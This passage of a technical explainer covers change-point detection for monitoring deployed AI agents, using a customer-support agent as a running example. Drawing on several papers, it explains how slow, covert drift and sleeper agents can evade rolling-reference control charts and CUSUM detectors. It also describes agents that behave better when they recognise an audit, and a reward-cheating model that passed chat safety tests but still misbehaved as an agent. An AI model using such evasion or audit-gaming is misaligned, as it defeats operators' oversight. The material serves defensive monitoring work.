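They used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes for each of three simulated environments, and ran each scenario 100 times. False alarms occurred in close to 5% of unchanged runs, which lasted 30 or 50 episodes. That corresponds to an ARL of about 600 to 1,000 episodes. When the researchers increased the penalty for movement, their tests detected every case, usually within a few episodes. Standard tests, including CUSUM, often missed the change. A test on the average reward missed it in the pendulum task even when the penalty had tripled.

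The weights can also hide a change. When the researchers lengthened the pendulum, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the main test did badly. Running three different tests in parallel gave reasonable results in every scenario.

These are old experiments on small simulated robots, but the method could work for any agent whose reward is still available in deployment. It assumes that unchanged episodes are independent and have the same distribution, which rules out an agent that keeps learning between episodes.

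### Monitoring agents that are still learning

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tried reward monitoring on two agents during training. One agent saw the colour of a target and sent a message, which the other used to find the target. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the colours or the rule for which target earned a reward.

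Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), averages the last eight episode rewards, measures how sharply this average has been moving, and tests whether recent movements are distributed differently from earlier ones. The table gives averages over three training runs per change.

| Change | Detector | Alarms before the change | Delay in episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward rule | PPR | 10.7 | 251 |
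| Reward rule | Averaged rewards only | 298 | 104 |
| Colours | PPR | 8.3 | 262 |
| Colours | Averaged rewards only | 300 | 52 |

The same test on unaveraged rewards raised almost no early alarms but detected each change in only one run of three.

The short delays for averaged rewards are little evidence that the detector noticed the changes. It raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before each change, so its next alarm would have come about as soon by chance. PPR's alarms before each change were around 2,000 episodes apart, so its delay of about 250 episodes is better than chance. But it raised only about 12 alarms in the 20,000 episodes after each change, hardly more often than before, so an operator who received one would have had little reason to think it was real. Some of the alarms before each change may also have been responses to real changes, because the agents were still learning.

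PPR was also sensitive to its settings. Averaging ten rewards instead of eight increased the delay after the colour change from 262 episodes to 1,100. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose the final settings partly from results on the same three runs, so PPR could perform worse on new runs.

### Fixed and rolling reference periods

A monitor for a changing agent also needs a reference period. A fixed period, such as the first month of deployment, leads to alarms whenever the agent or its workload changes legitimately. A rolling period, such as the most recent month, avoids many of these alarms, but a lasting failure gradually becomes part of the reference data and is then treated as normal.

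*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrated this with five question-answering language-model agents with memories. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, and agents could learn the new answers by asking one another. They needed to do so, because agents that never replaced old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions.

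The researchers summarised the group's answers in one number per round. With a fixed reference period of rounds 100 to 300, the chart repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned, but with a rolling reference of the last 200 rounds, the number mostly stayed within the chart's limits.

Helm and colleagues also prove that a rolling reference gives the monitor only a limited time to detect a lasting shift. Once the reference contains only data from after the shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. They argue that a CUSUM detector with a rolling reference has the same weakness, which an adversary can exploit by changing an agent's behaviour slowly.

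If the support team uses its last 500 audited tickets as the reference, it has ten days to detect a break before the reference contains only tickets from after it. That is probably enough time to detect a rise to 30%, but not a rise to 12%, which takes about 4,400 tickets to detect even when the old rate is known.

It seems best to keep a fixed limit on unsolved tickets, because the intended goal hasn't changed. A rolling reference suits message length and the mix of tickets better, since these can change harmlessly. When one of them changes, the team could audit extra tickets before accepting the new data as normal. A fixed reference can still be unreliable if its data is poor. In Şenol's long conversations, for instance, accuracy was already falling in the turns meant to define normal behaviour.

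### How WATCH adapts to a harmless input shift

WATCH, the monitor from the earlier sepsis example, monitors a model that predicts an outcome *y* from an input *x*. It adjusts what counts as normal when the inputs change but keeps checking the outcomes.

WATCH compares the error of each new prediction with past errors. The conformal p-value is the share of errors at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the order of the data doesn't matter, as with independent data from one distribution, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

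**Betting on the ranks.** WATCH then bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. One of its bets multiplies the stake by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The running total is called a conformal test martingale. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, as in an e-detector, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. WATCH can also combine these bets in a Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which guarantees an ARL instead.

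**Reweighting the past.** An ordinary martingale of this kind also raises alarms for harmless input shifts. To avoid this, WATCH gives each past case the weight

w(x) = g(x) / f(x),

where *f* is the old distribution of inputs and *g* the new one. It estimates the ratio with a classifier that learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

Suppose a model predicts how long each support problem will take to fix, and the reference data contain 80 password problems and 20 device faults. Only one of those password problems and eight of those device faults had larger errors than a new device fault, so its p-value is about 0.09, which looks slightly unusual. If the mix of incoming problems shifts to 40% password problems and 60% device faults, each past password problem gets a weight of 0.5 and each past device fault a weight of 3. The p-value rises to about 0.25, because the error is ordinary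 for a device fault. But if fixes for device faults stop working, the errors will be large even compared with past device faults, and reweighting won't prevent an alarm.

### How WATCH distinguishes kinds of shift

A second martingale uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, WATCH starts reweighting, and the two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Inputs only | Inputs and outcomes | Suggested cause |
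| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild input shift that WATCH can adapt to |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input shift too extreme to adapt to |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

This could mislead a support team when both kinds of shift happen together. A product release might change what customers write about and also stop the standard fixes from working. Both martingales would raise an alarm, and a team using the table would attribute the alarms to the inputs. A poor classifier can cause a similar mistake. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, WATCH raised an alarm when it used a simple classifier that couldn't separate old inputs from new ones, but it handled the same shift well with a small neural network.

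In their main test of a harmless shift, the researchers ran the model on medical survey data and moved the sample towards younger, more educated people after 500 observations. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. On images with mild corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale but missed slightly more of the harmful shifts.

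They altered the outcomes in three datasets to test detection of concept shift. The next table compares WATCH with earlier methods that directly track how often the outcome falls outside the model's predicted range. Delays are counted in labelled observations.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Earlier method, same limit | WATCH, ARL of 20,000 | Earlier method, same ARL |
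| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical survey | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detects changes three to five times faster than the earlier method under the stricter limit, but the advantage is much smaller when both methods only have to meet an ARL. In that case, WATCH's computation still takes under a second per run, compared with 82 to 216 seconds for the earlier method. An ordinary martingale detected the concept shifts about as fast as WATCH, so the main benefit of reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

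The false-alarm guarantee has two gaps that matter for agents. The original theorem omitted a necessary condition, which Prinster and colleagues added after using Claude Opus 5 to review the proof. The condition is that once the past values are known, their order must not help predict the next one. Clustered tickets violate this condition, and so can an agent whose latest failure affects its next task. In a counterexample with three observations, a bettor who exploits the order gains 8.3% on average from a bet even though nothing has changed.

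The second gap appears once WATCH starts reweighting, because it then compares every new case with the same past data, and the p-values may depend on each other. The guarantee still holds if the team collects fresh comparison data for each case, or if there are enough past data to match the true distribution. Prinster and colleagues haven't tested WATCH on AI agents but list this as future work.

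### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

WATCH needs outcomes that reflect how well the model works. In medicine, they often don't, because doctors act on the predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return without extra care. If doctors arrange follow-up for 40 of the 100 at random and this halves their risk, 48 return. If the doctors come to trust the model more and follow up 80, only 36 return. The model now looks less accurate, although its predictions are as good as before.

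One remedy is to monitor only patients who received no extra care. Their overall error rate can still mislead, because most of them had low predicted risks. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead monitor how often the outcome occurs among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. They prove that this works under either of two conditions:

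- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- The decision also depends on something the records leave out, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

The second condition is enough because a constant bias cancels out when the monitor compares two periods. If untreated patients' risk is always ten percentage points below that of similar patients overall, a rise from 20% to 30% among the untreated means a rise from 30% to 40% overall. Under either condition, detection slows if doctors treat nearly every high-risk patient, because few untreated ones remain to monitor.

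The researchers applied their method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the model they had left unchanged, while a version they kept retraining stayed accurate.

The support company would have the same problem if engineers took over tickets that a judge model flags as unsolved. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the agent's failures and wrongly flags 5% of its successes. After the product change, the agent would fail on 300 of every 1,000 tickets. The judge would flag 240 of these failures and 35 successes, and engineers would take over all 275. Of the remaining 725 tickets, 60 would be unsolved, or 8.3%. This is below the old rate of 10%, so audits of the remaining tickets would raise no alarm, even though the agent fails three times as often as before. To avoid this, an engineer could grade the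 agent's proposed fixes on a random sample of all tickets before other engineers replace any of them.

Audits that favour complaints need a different correction. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tickets lead to a complaint, and 60 of those 100 are unsolved, along with 40 of the other 900. If staff audit half the tickets with complaints and 2% of the rest, about 45% of the audited tickets are unsolved, though the true rate is 10%. Weighting each audited ticket by 1 divided by its chance of selection corrects this, so a ticket with a complaint counts as 2 tickets and any other counts as 50. The team has to record those chances when it selects the tickets. The large weights also make the estimate noisy, since each unsolved ticket without a complaint adds 50 to the estimated number of failures.

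## Shifts caused by an adversary

The delay formulas so far assume that a proxy breaks by accident, through a change in the world whose size doesn't depend on the threshold the team has already set. An adversary can violate this assumption in different ways, depending on what they control.

An outsider can change the environment. Suppose fraudsters discover that the support agent grants refunds to get tickets closed, and they start sending false claims, which auditors count as failures. This is a proxy break because closing tickets no longer serves the intended goal, but here the fraudsters decide how many claims to send each day. Lorden's criterion already allows for an attack at the worst possible moment, but it takes the post-change distribution as given. Fraudsters who know roughly how sensitive the detector is can choose that distribution.

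An intruder can corrupt the monitored stream, for example by altering audit labels in the company's database. The corrupted data then follow neither the pre-change nor the post-change distribution. The intruder can hide a real change, or cause so many false alarms that staff stop responding.

The agent's behaviour can also depend on what is monitored, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. If reviewers in training checked only tickets from large customers, an agent that learned to solve large customers' problems would have earned the same rewards as one that learned to solve everyone's. If staff also audit only large customers in deployment, the audit labels will look normal however badly the agent treats other customers.

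### The harm from a small, lasting change

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculate how much harm an adversary can do before a CUSUM detector raises an alarm. In their model, the monitored stream is continuous random noise. Its average is zero before the change and drifts at a rate μ afterwards, measured in standard deviations per unit of time. The adversary knows the required ARL, γ, and chooses μ. If the CUSUM threshold is *h*, then

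ARL = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1),

delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1).

For a fixed drift μ, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL γ, as before. This stops being true if the drift shrinks fast enough as the ARL grows. At μ = 1/√γ, the delay is about 0.563γ. For much smaller drifts, it approaches γ, so the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would.

Ramtin and colleagues define damage as drift times delay. A large drift does a lot of harm per unit of time but soon triggers an alarm, and a tiny one does little harm even though it lasts much longer. As γ grows, the most damaging drift shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, and the damage it does grows in proportion to √γ. The table gives the results of the exact formulas for an ARL of 10,000.

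| Drift | Detection delay | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

Under these formulas, the maximum damage is about 0.77√γ, at a drift of about 3.3/√γ. Even this maximum is a best case for the defender, because the model assumes a detector built for exactly the drift the adversary chose.

A follow-up paper by Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, covers separate observations, such as audit labels. In this paper, an adversary is covert if the delay grows in proportion to the ARL, which happens when the KL divergence *D* shrinks at least as fast as 1/γ. If *D* shrinks more slowly, the delay is about ln(γD)/D, shorter than the usual ln(γ)/D. The usual formula overestimates the delay here because the ARL guarantee behind it is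 especially conservative for small changes. If the unsolved rate rises from 10% to 12%, a threshold set for an actual ARL of 10,000 gives a delay of about 1,000 audited tickets, compared with 4,400 in the earlier table.

The peak in damage also depends on how harm grows with the size of the change. The proof covers harm proportional to a power of *D* between 0 and 1. Harm measured in extra unsolved tickets corresponds to a power of one half, because *D* grows with the square of a small change. If harm also grew with the square of the change, damage would be roughly ln(γD), and the adversary would gain nothing by keeping the change small. The proof also assumes that the adversary picks one distribution and never changes it.

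### Choosing an ARL when someone may be hiding

Applying these formulas to the audit labels gives the most harmful steady attack at each ARL. The table compares this attack with the accidental rise to 30%, assuming 50 audits and 1,000 closed tickets a day. In both cases, the team sets its threshold so that the actual ARL matches the target.

| ARL in tickets | Most harmful rise in the unsolved rate | Days until the alarm | Extra unsolved tickets from that attack | Extra unsolved tickets from a rise to 30% |
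| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 5 | 150 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 46 | 460 | 170 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 465 | 1,460 | 230 |

If a team makes false alarms ten times rarer, an accidental shift will leave only about 60 more customers with a broken product, but a hidden attack could do three times as much harm.

This favours a lower ARL wherever somebody could gain by staying hidden. With the earlier costs of $1,000 per investigation and $10 per affected customer, and one attack per 1,000 audited tickets, the ARL with the lowest worst-case cost is about 1,240 tickets, compared with 3,850 for the product change. If shifts were ten times rarer, the best ARL would rise to only about 5,700 for attacks, but to 38,500 for accidents.

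Auditing more tickets also reduces the largest possible harm, which halves if the company audits four times as many and accepts the same number of false alarms a year.

### A sleeper among agents that learn

These results assume that the team knows what is normal and that normal stays fixed. When agents learn, a team may prefer a rolling reference, which gives an adversary another way to stay hidden. Helm and colleagues tested this with the five question-answering agents described earlier. They converted every answer into a list of numbers, measured how far apart the agents' answers were within and between rounds, and reduced these distances to one number per round. Their chart raises an alarm when that number is more than *k* standard deviations from its average over the reference period, which is the last 200 rounds.

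The researchers then turned one of the five agents into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set time. From round 400, it answered some of the other agents' questions with a fixed, useless phrase, and the share of such answers rose to 75%.

In one run, the rise took ten rounds. The charted value exceeded the limits several times in a row, for both *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, and the other agents' accuracy fell sharply, then partly recovered. In another run, the rise took 800 rounds. The limits moved with the charted value, which mostly stayed inside them, and the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

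To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations with no sleeper, 100 with a rise over 100 rounds and 100 with a rise over 800. They replaced the language model, GPT-4o-mini, with a program that looks up stored answers, because several hundred full runs would have cost too much. The faster attack caused a clear spike in alarms at limits of two, three and five standard deviations. The slower attack caused fewer alarms at every limit, and at five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

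They also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents, but only with slow attacks. In one network of 100,000, each agent had about 1,000 contacts, 100 agents were sleepers, and the agents shared a pool of 500 questions. By the end, 57% of the honest agents had stored the sleepers' phrase, although alarms were no more frequent than in matching runs without sleepers. With only 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every honest agent, but in networks of 1,000 agents or more it also made alarms 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent. An operator could detect that increase, but only after many alarms.

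The simulations don't show how the chart would perform live, because the researchers calculated each round's number from the whole run, including later rounds. A live version would have to set its scale using an early reference period, and Helm and colleagues point out that an adversary active during that period could distort all the later numbers.

### What is proved about the trade-off

Helm and colleagues prove that, under a rolling reference, gradual interference can shift the whole system by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm in each round as close as desired to the false-alarm rate. Spreading the same total interference over more reference windows shrinks the change within any one window towards zero. The proof also requires enough sleeper agents to make the shift reliable.

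The theorem assumes that normal values are independent and follow one fixed distribution, but the values drift in the researchers' own simulation. The researchers expect the result to extend to dependent data, though the proof doesn't cover it.

A more important assumption is that the effect of interference doesn't fade. If agents correct old mistakes faster than a slow sleeper introduces new ones, the attack achieves little. The partial recovery after the fast attack suggests that agents correct some mistakes, so teams could make slow attacks less effective by having agents recheck what they have stored.

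The theorem also bounds the chance of an alarm in each round, not over the whole attack. With alarm limits at three standard deviations and normally distributed data, a false alarm occurs about once every 370 rounds. A 1,600-round attack would therefore see about four, and each gives investigators a chance to find the sleeper if they look further back than the latest window.

Helm and colleagues combine this theorem with the false alarms of fixed charts into what they call a learning-security trade-off. A rolling reference tolerates legitimate learning but misses slow attacks, while a fixed reference detects attacks but raises alarms for legitimate learning. They prove both failures, but not that a fixed reference catches every attack. The covert-adversary results show that small attacks can go undetected for a long time even when the detector has an exact model of normal behavior.

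Their broader claim, that no monitor of any kind can avoid the trade-off, is a conjecture, and whether it holds probably depends on what the monitor can observe. If learning and an attack produced streams with identical distributions, no rule could separate them, for the same reason that no rule can detect the product change from the closure rate. In the simulation, however, learning kept the agents' answers closer to the truth, while the sleeper moved them away from it. A monitor that graded the answers could allow them to change while holding their accuracy to a fixed standard.

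Forty of the 50 questions also had permanent answers, so once the agents had learned them, no legitimate changes could have set off a fixed chart that tracked only those questions. The study tested neither idea. The researchers expect the trade-off to persist for monitors that can read agents' internal activity or tool calls, but they call this an open question.

### Fixed anchors and unpredictable audits

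The support team's fixed limit on audited failures also helps catch slow attacks. If a rolling reference allows a rise of half a percentage point each month, the unsolved rate can go from 10% to 16% in a year without triggering an alarm. The rate would exceed a fixed limit of 12% in the fifth month. If the team sets the limit at the failure rate the company will accept, nobody can move it by tampering with early data.

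Helm and colleagues suggest running a rolling CUSUM alongside their simpler chart, because an attack that evades one may not evade the other. Running both requires only slightly higher thresholds. However, both detectors adapt to slow changes, so a detector with a fixed reference would be a more useful addition than the rolling CUSUM.

If an agent responds to monitoring, the team needs audits the agent can't predict. The team can draw the sample at random after the agent has finished its work, and audit real tickets instead of planted ones, which the agent might recognise. Audits provide less evidence even if the agent recognises only some of them. Suppose it leaves 30% of tickets unsolved, but only 10% when it recognises that an audit is coming. If it recognises 80% of audits, the audited tickets show an unsolved rate of 14%, and each label provides about 19 times less evidence than at 30%,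 while if it recognises every audit, the labels provide no evidence.

To check for this, different staff can draw and grade a second random sample through a separate system. If the unsolved rate is clearly higher in this sample than in the usual audits, either the agent is responding to those audits or somebody is altering their labels. With 100 tickets in each sample, true unsolved rates of 10% and 30% would produce a clear difference about 95% of the time.

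### Voting among signals

Adding up the evidence from several signals is dangerous when an intruder may control one of them. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) studies at least three independent sensors, one of which may report anything. If that sensor constantly reports strong evidence of a change, it can push a pooled CUSUM to its threshold when nothing has changed. Restoring the ARL requires a far higher threshold, which makes the detection delay grow in proportion to the ARL instead of its logarithm.

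Their remedy runs a separate CUSUM on each sensor and raises the final alarm only when a second sensor raises its own. One corrupted sensor can't trigger the final alarm alone, and it can't block it if the other sensors respond. The delay again grows logarithmically, but with three sensors its guaranteed bound is about six times the delay of a pooled detector with no corrupted sensors. With more sensors, it is faster to divide them into three groups and wait for a second group to raise an alarm.

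More generally, to tolerate *f* corrupted signals, a vote needs at least 2*f* + 1 signals and should require *f* + 1 alarms. The signals have to be independent, so three judge models that read the same altered transcript count as one signal.

A support team could also miss a correct alarm by making its detectors vote. After the product change, the audit labels change, but the action counts and judge scores may not. In that case, requiring two of the three signals to agree would suppress the only correct alarm. Voting works better among several separate sets of audits that could each detect the break alone.

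*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calculates how many sensors are needed to keep the worst-case chance of failing to detect an attack within a set time below an acceptable level. The calculation assumes that the defender knows the limits on the adversary's resources.

### Detection as a game

A team can limit a hidden adversary's gains by deciding how much harm per observation is worth detecting. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) analyses this as a game between an attacker and a defender. A mediator, such as a route-planning service, repeatedly recommends an action to each player. Normally, each player does best by following the recommendations as long as the others do, which economists call a correlated equilibrium. The attacker takes over the recommendations to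 hurt one player, who sees only her own payoffs.

Without a lower limit on loss, the attacker could cause tiny losses for a very long time. Kazari and colleagues therefore require an average loss of at least ε per round. For each size of loss, they find the manipulation that minimizes the KL divergence from normal payoffs, much like the least favourable distributions used in robust detection. Their detector, a version of the generalized likelihood ratio rule, searches over these manipulations. Because the minimum loss is fixed, the detection delay again grows only logarithmically with the ARL.

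In a small two-player game, the normal payoff was 6.08 per round and ε was 0.5. With an ARL of 50,000 rounds, the most harmful attack lasted about 500 rounds and reduced the victim's total payoff by less than 250, or about 8% of her normal payoff over that time. The detector also worked against randomly chosen manipulations outside the set it was designed for, and in a traffic simulation with 528 players on the Sioux Falls road network.

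The defender can choose ε based on a planning horizon. If the small game lasts only 500 rounds, an attack that does less than 0.5 of damage per round does less than 250 in total, even if nobody ever detects it. Likewise, if the support company can tolerate 3,650 extra unsolved tickets a year out of 365,000, a rise of less than one percentage point stays within its limit, so it could design its detector for a rise to 11%. The analysis assumes that the defender knows the normal payoffs and that the attacker's manipulation stays the same once it starts.

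### Testing whether agents keep to an agreed strategy

When several agents interact, a monitor can also test whether each one keeps to a known strategy. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds this test from bets, as e-detectors do, so an observer can check the result at any time. The bets make money when observed payoffs repeatedly violate the conditions for an equilibrium, in which no player benefits from deviating. In large games, where the monitor runs many tests at once, the method limits the expected share of false findings. In games whose state changes in response to the players' actions, it tests whether agents follow a specified policy.

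In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), the players themselves run this kind of test. Each player tracks how often the others choose each action, bets against the claim that they are following the agreed strategy, and punishes a deviation once the evidence passes a threshold. The approach needs two conditions, and the paper proves one of them only under a simplifying assumption.

Both methods start betting at a fixed time, so an agent that deviates after a long compliant period may take longer to catch unless the monitor keeps starting new bets. They also need an agreed strategy to test against. A support company could write one for some actions, such as granting refunds, and test whether the agent follows it. That would help detect a change in the agent's behaviour, but it would not help after the product change, because the agent keeps sending the same fixes.

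## Testing the detector and acting on its alarms

Before relying on a detector, a team can test it on streams where the team controls when and how the proxy breaks. Once the agent is deployed, an alarm only indicates that the stream has probably changed. The team still has to find out why before deciding what to do with the agent.

### A trial with injected breaks

The support team first replays audit labels from periods when the agent worked well, in their original order, and counts the alarms. To show that at most 5% of unchanged streams produce an alarm, the team needs 59 streams with no alarms, as calculated earlier.

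It then injects breaks into copies of these streams. The simplest way is to choose a change point and relabel some of the later solved tickets as unsolved. Relabelling each solved ticket with probability

(q − 0.1) / 0.9

raises the unsolved rate from 10% to *q*. For a rise to 30%, that means relabelling 22% of solved tickets. The team should vary the size and speed of the break, and place some change points right after unusually good stretches.

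The trial also needs benign shifts. For example, the team can resample old tickets to recreate the earlier shift from password problems to device faults.

The table gives approximate results, calculated from theory, for the CUSUM detector built for a 30% rate with a threshold of 9.21. At 50 audits a day, auditing 500 tickets takes ten days.

| Stream | Runs with an alarm within 500 tickets | Average wait for an alarm, in tickets |
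| --- | --- | --- |
| No change, independent tickets | 0.3% | 145,000 |
| No change, clustered tickets | 9% | 5,500 |
| Sudden rise to 30% | Nearly 100% | 60 |
| Sudden rise to 20% | 93% | 230 |
| Sudden rise to 15% | 23% | 1,800 |
| Steady rise to 30% over 1,000 tickets | 33% | 550 |
| Benign shift towards device faults | 93% | 230 |

The steady rise leaves about 650 extra customers with a broken product before the alarm, compared with 240 for the sudden rise. The benign shift also brings the unsolved rate to 20%, so this detector can't tell it from a real break of that size.

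Delays, misses and false alarms are misleading when reported separately. A detector that raised alarms at random, once per 100 tickets on average, would "catch" 99% of breaks within 500 tickets. An average delay that leaves out missed breaks can also make a detector look much faster than it is. For the rise to 15%, the average delay is under 300 tickets if only alarms within 500 tickets are counted, but 1,800 over all runs.

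### What a successful trial leaves open

Relabelling tests only the alarm rule, because it assumes reviewers would notice the new failures. A better test uses a copy of the product in which one standard fix wears off after a day. The agent answers old tickets on this copy, and reviewers who don't know about the change grade its work. Unlike relabelling, this trial will show whether they grade too early to see the fix wear off.

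Even this test covers only failures that someone anticipated. The designers who left a pandemic out of the scheduling assistant's training would probably have left it out of the test too.

The agent may also behave differently in a trial. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on its training rewards. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Passing a trial is therefore better evidence if the trial uses real tickets and the agent's usual tools.

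### From an alarm to a cause

Suppose the company releases its product change on a Monday morning, just before audited ticket 2,001. Reviewers grade each day's sample of 50 tickets the next day, because the standard fix takes a day to wear off. On Wednesday morning, ticket 2,060 pushes the CUSUM total over its threshold of 9.21.

**Estimating the change point.** The total was last at zero after ticket 2,003, so the estimated change point is ticket 2,004. Of the 57 tickets since then, 18 were unsolved, which adds up to 9.97 nats of evidence. The estimated change point is only three tickets late, but errors of a dozen tickets or more in either direction are common, so the team should list everything that changed from Friday to Tuesday, including product releases, updates to the agent, the mix of tickets and the instructions given to reviewers.

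**Drawing fresh audit labels.** The 57 tickets make the problem look worse than it is, because the alarm went off when they looked unusually bad. The team draws another 100 of Monday's closed tickets at random and decides in advance that 20 or more unsolved will confirm the break. At the normal unsolved rate, a sample would reach 20 about 0.2% of the time, compared with 99% at a rate of 30%. The audits take about 17 hours of work in total, so four reviewers can finish them on Wednesday. They find 31 unsolved tickets, which confirms the break.

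**Narrowing down the cause.** The reviewers sort the 100 tickets by the fix the agent sent. Of the 35 that received one particular reset, 24 are unsolved, compared with 7 of the other 65, which is close to normal. An engineer then tries the reset on both versions of the product. It lasts on the old version but wears off after a day on the new one, so this is a concept shift. A WATCH alarm for outcomes but not for inputs would also suggest this.

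### Checking whether the model has changed

The release explains the timing, but the model behind the agent could have changed in the same week. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded answers from its Claude models in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

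To check for this, the support team keeps a frozen set of 200 old tickets, with the tool results the agent received. Before deployment, the team ran the agent on them twice, and the agent chose a different fix on 6 of the 200. On Wednesday the team runs the agent on them again, and its fix differs from the first run on 7. Allowing for chance, a change in the agent could have affected roughly 4% of these tickets at most. That is too few to explain a rise of 20 percentage points in the unsolved rate.

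The frozen tickets test the whole agent, including the company's own instructions to the model. Chauvin and colleagues built a less expensive test for the model alone, called B3IT, which needs only the model's output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by *d*. At temperature *T*, a setting that controls how random the output is, the probability of the higher-scoring token is

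1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

ignoring all other tokens. If the scores tie, each token appears half the time. Now suppose an update raises one score by just 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Ten identical answers in a row would then be strong evidence of a change, because an even split produces them only 0.2% of the time. An ordinary prompt, where one token is far ahead, would give the same answer before and after the update.

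B3IT finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. Chauvin and colleagues ran the method on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. In tests with known changes, B3IT performed about as well as methods that need the model's token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only output.

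B3IT's sensitivity makes it harder to diagnose a broken proxy, because the test can also pick up output changes from new graphics chips or compiler settings that don't make the agent any worse at its job. After a positive result, the team should therefore check the agent's work before concluding that the proxy has broken. The test also compares only two points in time, and a team that repeats it every day with a 1% false-positive rate will get a false alarm about every 100 days.

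### Measuring drift in a model's dispositions

Kaplan's instrument measures whether a model's dispositions have changed, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. This is closer to what a team needs to know than whether the output has changed at all. The instrument has four parts:

- A null test compares two samples from the same model, to show how much they differ by chance.
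- Known doses of harmful training show how large a change the instrument can detect.
- A breakdown of the noise shows how much comes from the model and how much from the judge that grades it.
- When the instrument finds nothing, it gives a limit on how large a change it could have missed.

Two of the question sets, on self-interest and on accepting oversight, each have 30 questions, with six wordings per question. Answers to different wordings of a question tend to agree, so Kaplan treats each set as 30 independent questions, not 180. A third set contains 35 clearly harmful requests.

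Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. The null test showed no difference, and the instrument reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, the overall score did not change even though some of the individual scores did. For the same reason, a support team should report results on its frozen tickets by type as well as in total.

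The most surprising result came from Qwen, which reasons before it answers. Even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, and a clear change appeared only at 90%. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased, in line with readings of its internal activity.

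A company that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money could see new failures even if the model's weights haven't changed. The team needs to run its frozen prompts with the same reasoning setting as the deployed agent, and should also run them with reasoning turned off.

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors mostly cancel out when the same judge grades the model before and after a change. They don't cancel out if the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots, which is a danger with fixes that look right in the transcript. The instrument has so far been tested only on two small models with deliberately induced drift.

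### Matching the response to the evidence

The team may have to act before it finishes investigating. With the earlier costs, about 79% of alarms are real and each day of a real break costs $2,000 in affected customers. Waiting a day therefore costs about $1,600 on average, so temporarily restricting the agent is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

| What the team finds | Reasonable response |
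| --- | --- |
| About 10% of freshly audited tickets are unsolved, and nothing relevant has changed | Restart the detector with the same reference period |
| The fresh audits are unclear, with 16 of 100 unsolved, for example | Audit more tickets |
| Another stream has changed, but audits remain normal | Start a new reference period for that stream only |
| One kind of ticket goes wrong | Reduce the agent's autonomy on those tickets, so that an engineer approves each fix |
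| Many kinds of ticket go wrong | Fall back to human staff or a system that still works |
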